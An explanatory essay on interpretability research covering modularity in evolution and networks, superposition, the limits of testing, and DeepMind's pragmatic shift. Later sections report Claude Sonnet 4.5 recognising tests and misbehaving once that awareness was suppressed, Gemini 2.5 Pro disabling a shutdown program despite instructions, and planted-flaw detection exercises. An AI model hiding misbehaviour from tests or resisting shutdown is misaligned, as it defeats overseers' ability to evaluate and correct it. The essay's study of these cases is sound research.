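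In 2005 Kashtan and Alon used simulated evolution to find out where modules come from. When they rewarded logic circuits for computing one fixed function, the circuits became a tangle. When they instead changed the function every 20 generations, always to one with the same sub-problems, the circuits became modular and evolved faster. For example, one goal might be to detect that exactly one of *X* and *Y* is true *and* exactly one of *Z* and *W* is true, and the next might replace "and" with "or". A circuit with a separate part for each pair can switch goals by changing its last gate, while a tangled circuit may have to change almost everywhere. Kashtan and Alon suggest that changing goals pushes a population towards designs that are only a few mutations away from a good solution to each goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues,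 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

Wentworth applies this result to living things in *Evolution of Modularity*. Different bacteria have to find different chemicals and move in different ways, and they have separate parts for sensing, processing and swimming. Animals may need to eat new food without breathing differently, and they have separate organs for the two. The ribosome's task hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. (Hartwell's group used the ribosome as an example of a module, and the ribosome as a whole is one.) Wentworth says he has seen no quantitative evidence that modules evolved this way in nature.

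Other simulations show that changing goals are neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, hosts and parasites evolved against each other, so their targets kept changing, but no parameter setting produced more modular networks, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved small neural networks towards a fixed goal, recognising objects on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina. Selecting only for performance gave networks without modules, but modules appeared when the researchers also penalised connections.

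These experiments don't give a clear prediction for language models. A model's training texts change at every step and share many sub-problems, such as grammar and arithmetic, much like Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. But each step mixes many texts, so the model never spends a long stretch on one goal, as Kashtan and Alon's networks did for 20 generations, and the average goal stays the same throughout training. Ordinary training also does little to limit the number of connections.

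The evidence from trained networks is mixed too. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues found that trained image classifiers often divide into groups of neurons more clearly than networks with the same weights shuffled. That same year, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that networks trained on tasks requiring the same operation in two situations often learned it twice instead of using one module for both. A cell, by contrast, uses the same ribosomes to make nearly all its proteins.

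Penalising connections seems to work in language models as well. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict text equally well. But such models take far more computation to train, so companies are unlikely to replace their main models with them. Researchers who study ordinary language models may find modules but can't assume they exist.

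### Differences between the two objects

Neural networks are easier to study than cells in some ways and harder in others:

| | Cells | Neural networks | Easier to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Biologists measure some of the molecules, often as an average over many cells | Researchers can read every weight and activation | Neural networks |
| Copies | Genetically identical cells still differ | Copies are exact | Neural networks |
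| Interventions | Making a new strain takes days or weeks | An ablation takes seconds, and researchers can undo it | Neural networks |
| Automation | Robots handle living material | Programs can run millions of experiments, and AI models can label the results | Neural networks |
| Parts | A gene may have many effects but is a separate stretch of DNA | Many concepts share the same neurons | Cells |
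| Lifespan | A species changes little during a career | Companies replace their models within months | Cells |
| Purpose | Explaining typical behaviour is often enough | Developers need to rule out rare harmful behaviour | Cells |

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in the Pythia models that respond to phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons seemed to respond to only one phrase until the researchers looked at more text, where the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The model can still recognise a phrase by combining several of these neurons. Suppose that three neurons each respond with a strength of 1 to "social security" and to some other phrases, but that no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their total response is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Sharing neurons in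 this way, called superposition, lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, so removing one neuron slightly damages many features.

Rare responses are also easy to miss. In a sample of 300 million tokens, one neuron responded to a wide variety of phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to the same fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seemed to have a single role, such as one active in French text, but they warn that proving such a neuron does nothing else is extremely difficult.

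The French neurons also illustrate how findings can become less useful when a new model replaces an old one. Removing one from the smallest Pythia model increased its prediction error on French text by 8%, but removing one from a model about 100 times larger increased it by only 0.2%, so a description of the small model's neuron would be of little use to someone studying the large one. Biologists can still build on the chemotaxis experiments of 1999 because other laboratories have the same species. Interpretability researchers can build on old results too if the reported convergence between networks is real and later models develop the same features and circuits as earlier ones.

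Ruling out rare behaviour is the hardest problem, because tests alone can't do it. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each conversation, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is still about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. So after a million tests without a failure, the true rate could easily be 3 in a million. With 100 million conversations a day, that would be 300 failures a day, and more if users deliberately look for them.

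Doctors have a similar problem with cancer, which can start in one cell out of trillions. They can prevent and treat some cancers without predicting which cell will go wrong, because they know some of the mechanisms, such as mutations that keep Ras switched on. Knowing a mechanism can likewise tell AI developers where to look for failures. But to prove that a model will never do something, they would need to know they had not missed any mechanism that could produce it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If Sonnet contained a billion, Anthropic would have found about 3% of them.

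### What the laboratories are doing

These difficulties persuaded one of the largest interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind, to change its goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, grew more pessimistic about ambitious work in the middle of 2024, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda also said he had been converted to linear probes, which he called boring but effective.

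In early December 2025 the team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They no longer aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Instead, they choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first. They regret spending much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately and sparsely, because scores for accuracy and sparsity did not show whether the autoencoders were useful.

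Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on tests that earlier models had sometimes failed, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing this awareness from its activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the same case to argue that researchers can help with safety without understanding the whole model.

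Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems but was told that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

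One reader of the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, so researchers who must justify every project by its use may miss the most important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a team trying to pursue both understanding and a measurable score will end up pursuing only the score. The DeepMind team concede that the reader might be right, and disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research to do. They suggest pausing to reassess after about two weeks.

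The chemotaxis work suggests a compromise. Barkai and Leibler were trying to explain a puzzle rather than cure a disease, but they made a prediction that other scientists could test within two years. The DeepMind team accepts such predictions as a measure of progress, so its rules would allow a project like this. The rules would probably have excluded much of the early work on backup heads, because the team no longer considers GPT-2 small a good place to explore without a specific reason.

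Other organisations have kept more ambitious goals. In 2025 Amodei announced that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and the company Goodfire wants to trace problems to their causes inside a model and fix them with precise edits. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues still described the field as split between an ambitious camp and a pragmatic one, though the two camps overlap in their daily work. Lindsey's team explores more freely than Nanda's and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check, but both teams use probes and steering, and their companies have both built probes into their products.

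It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic reaches its goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Anthropic has tried to get around this by having one team plant a flaw in a model and other teams look for it. Several teams found the flaw, some of them with interpretability tools. Researchers could repeat the exercise with many kinds of flaw to estimate what share they detect. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in training, and a high detection rate would not show that researchers can find kinds of flaw nobody has thought of planting.
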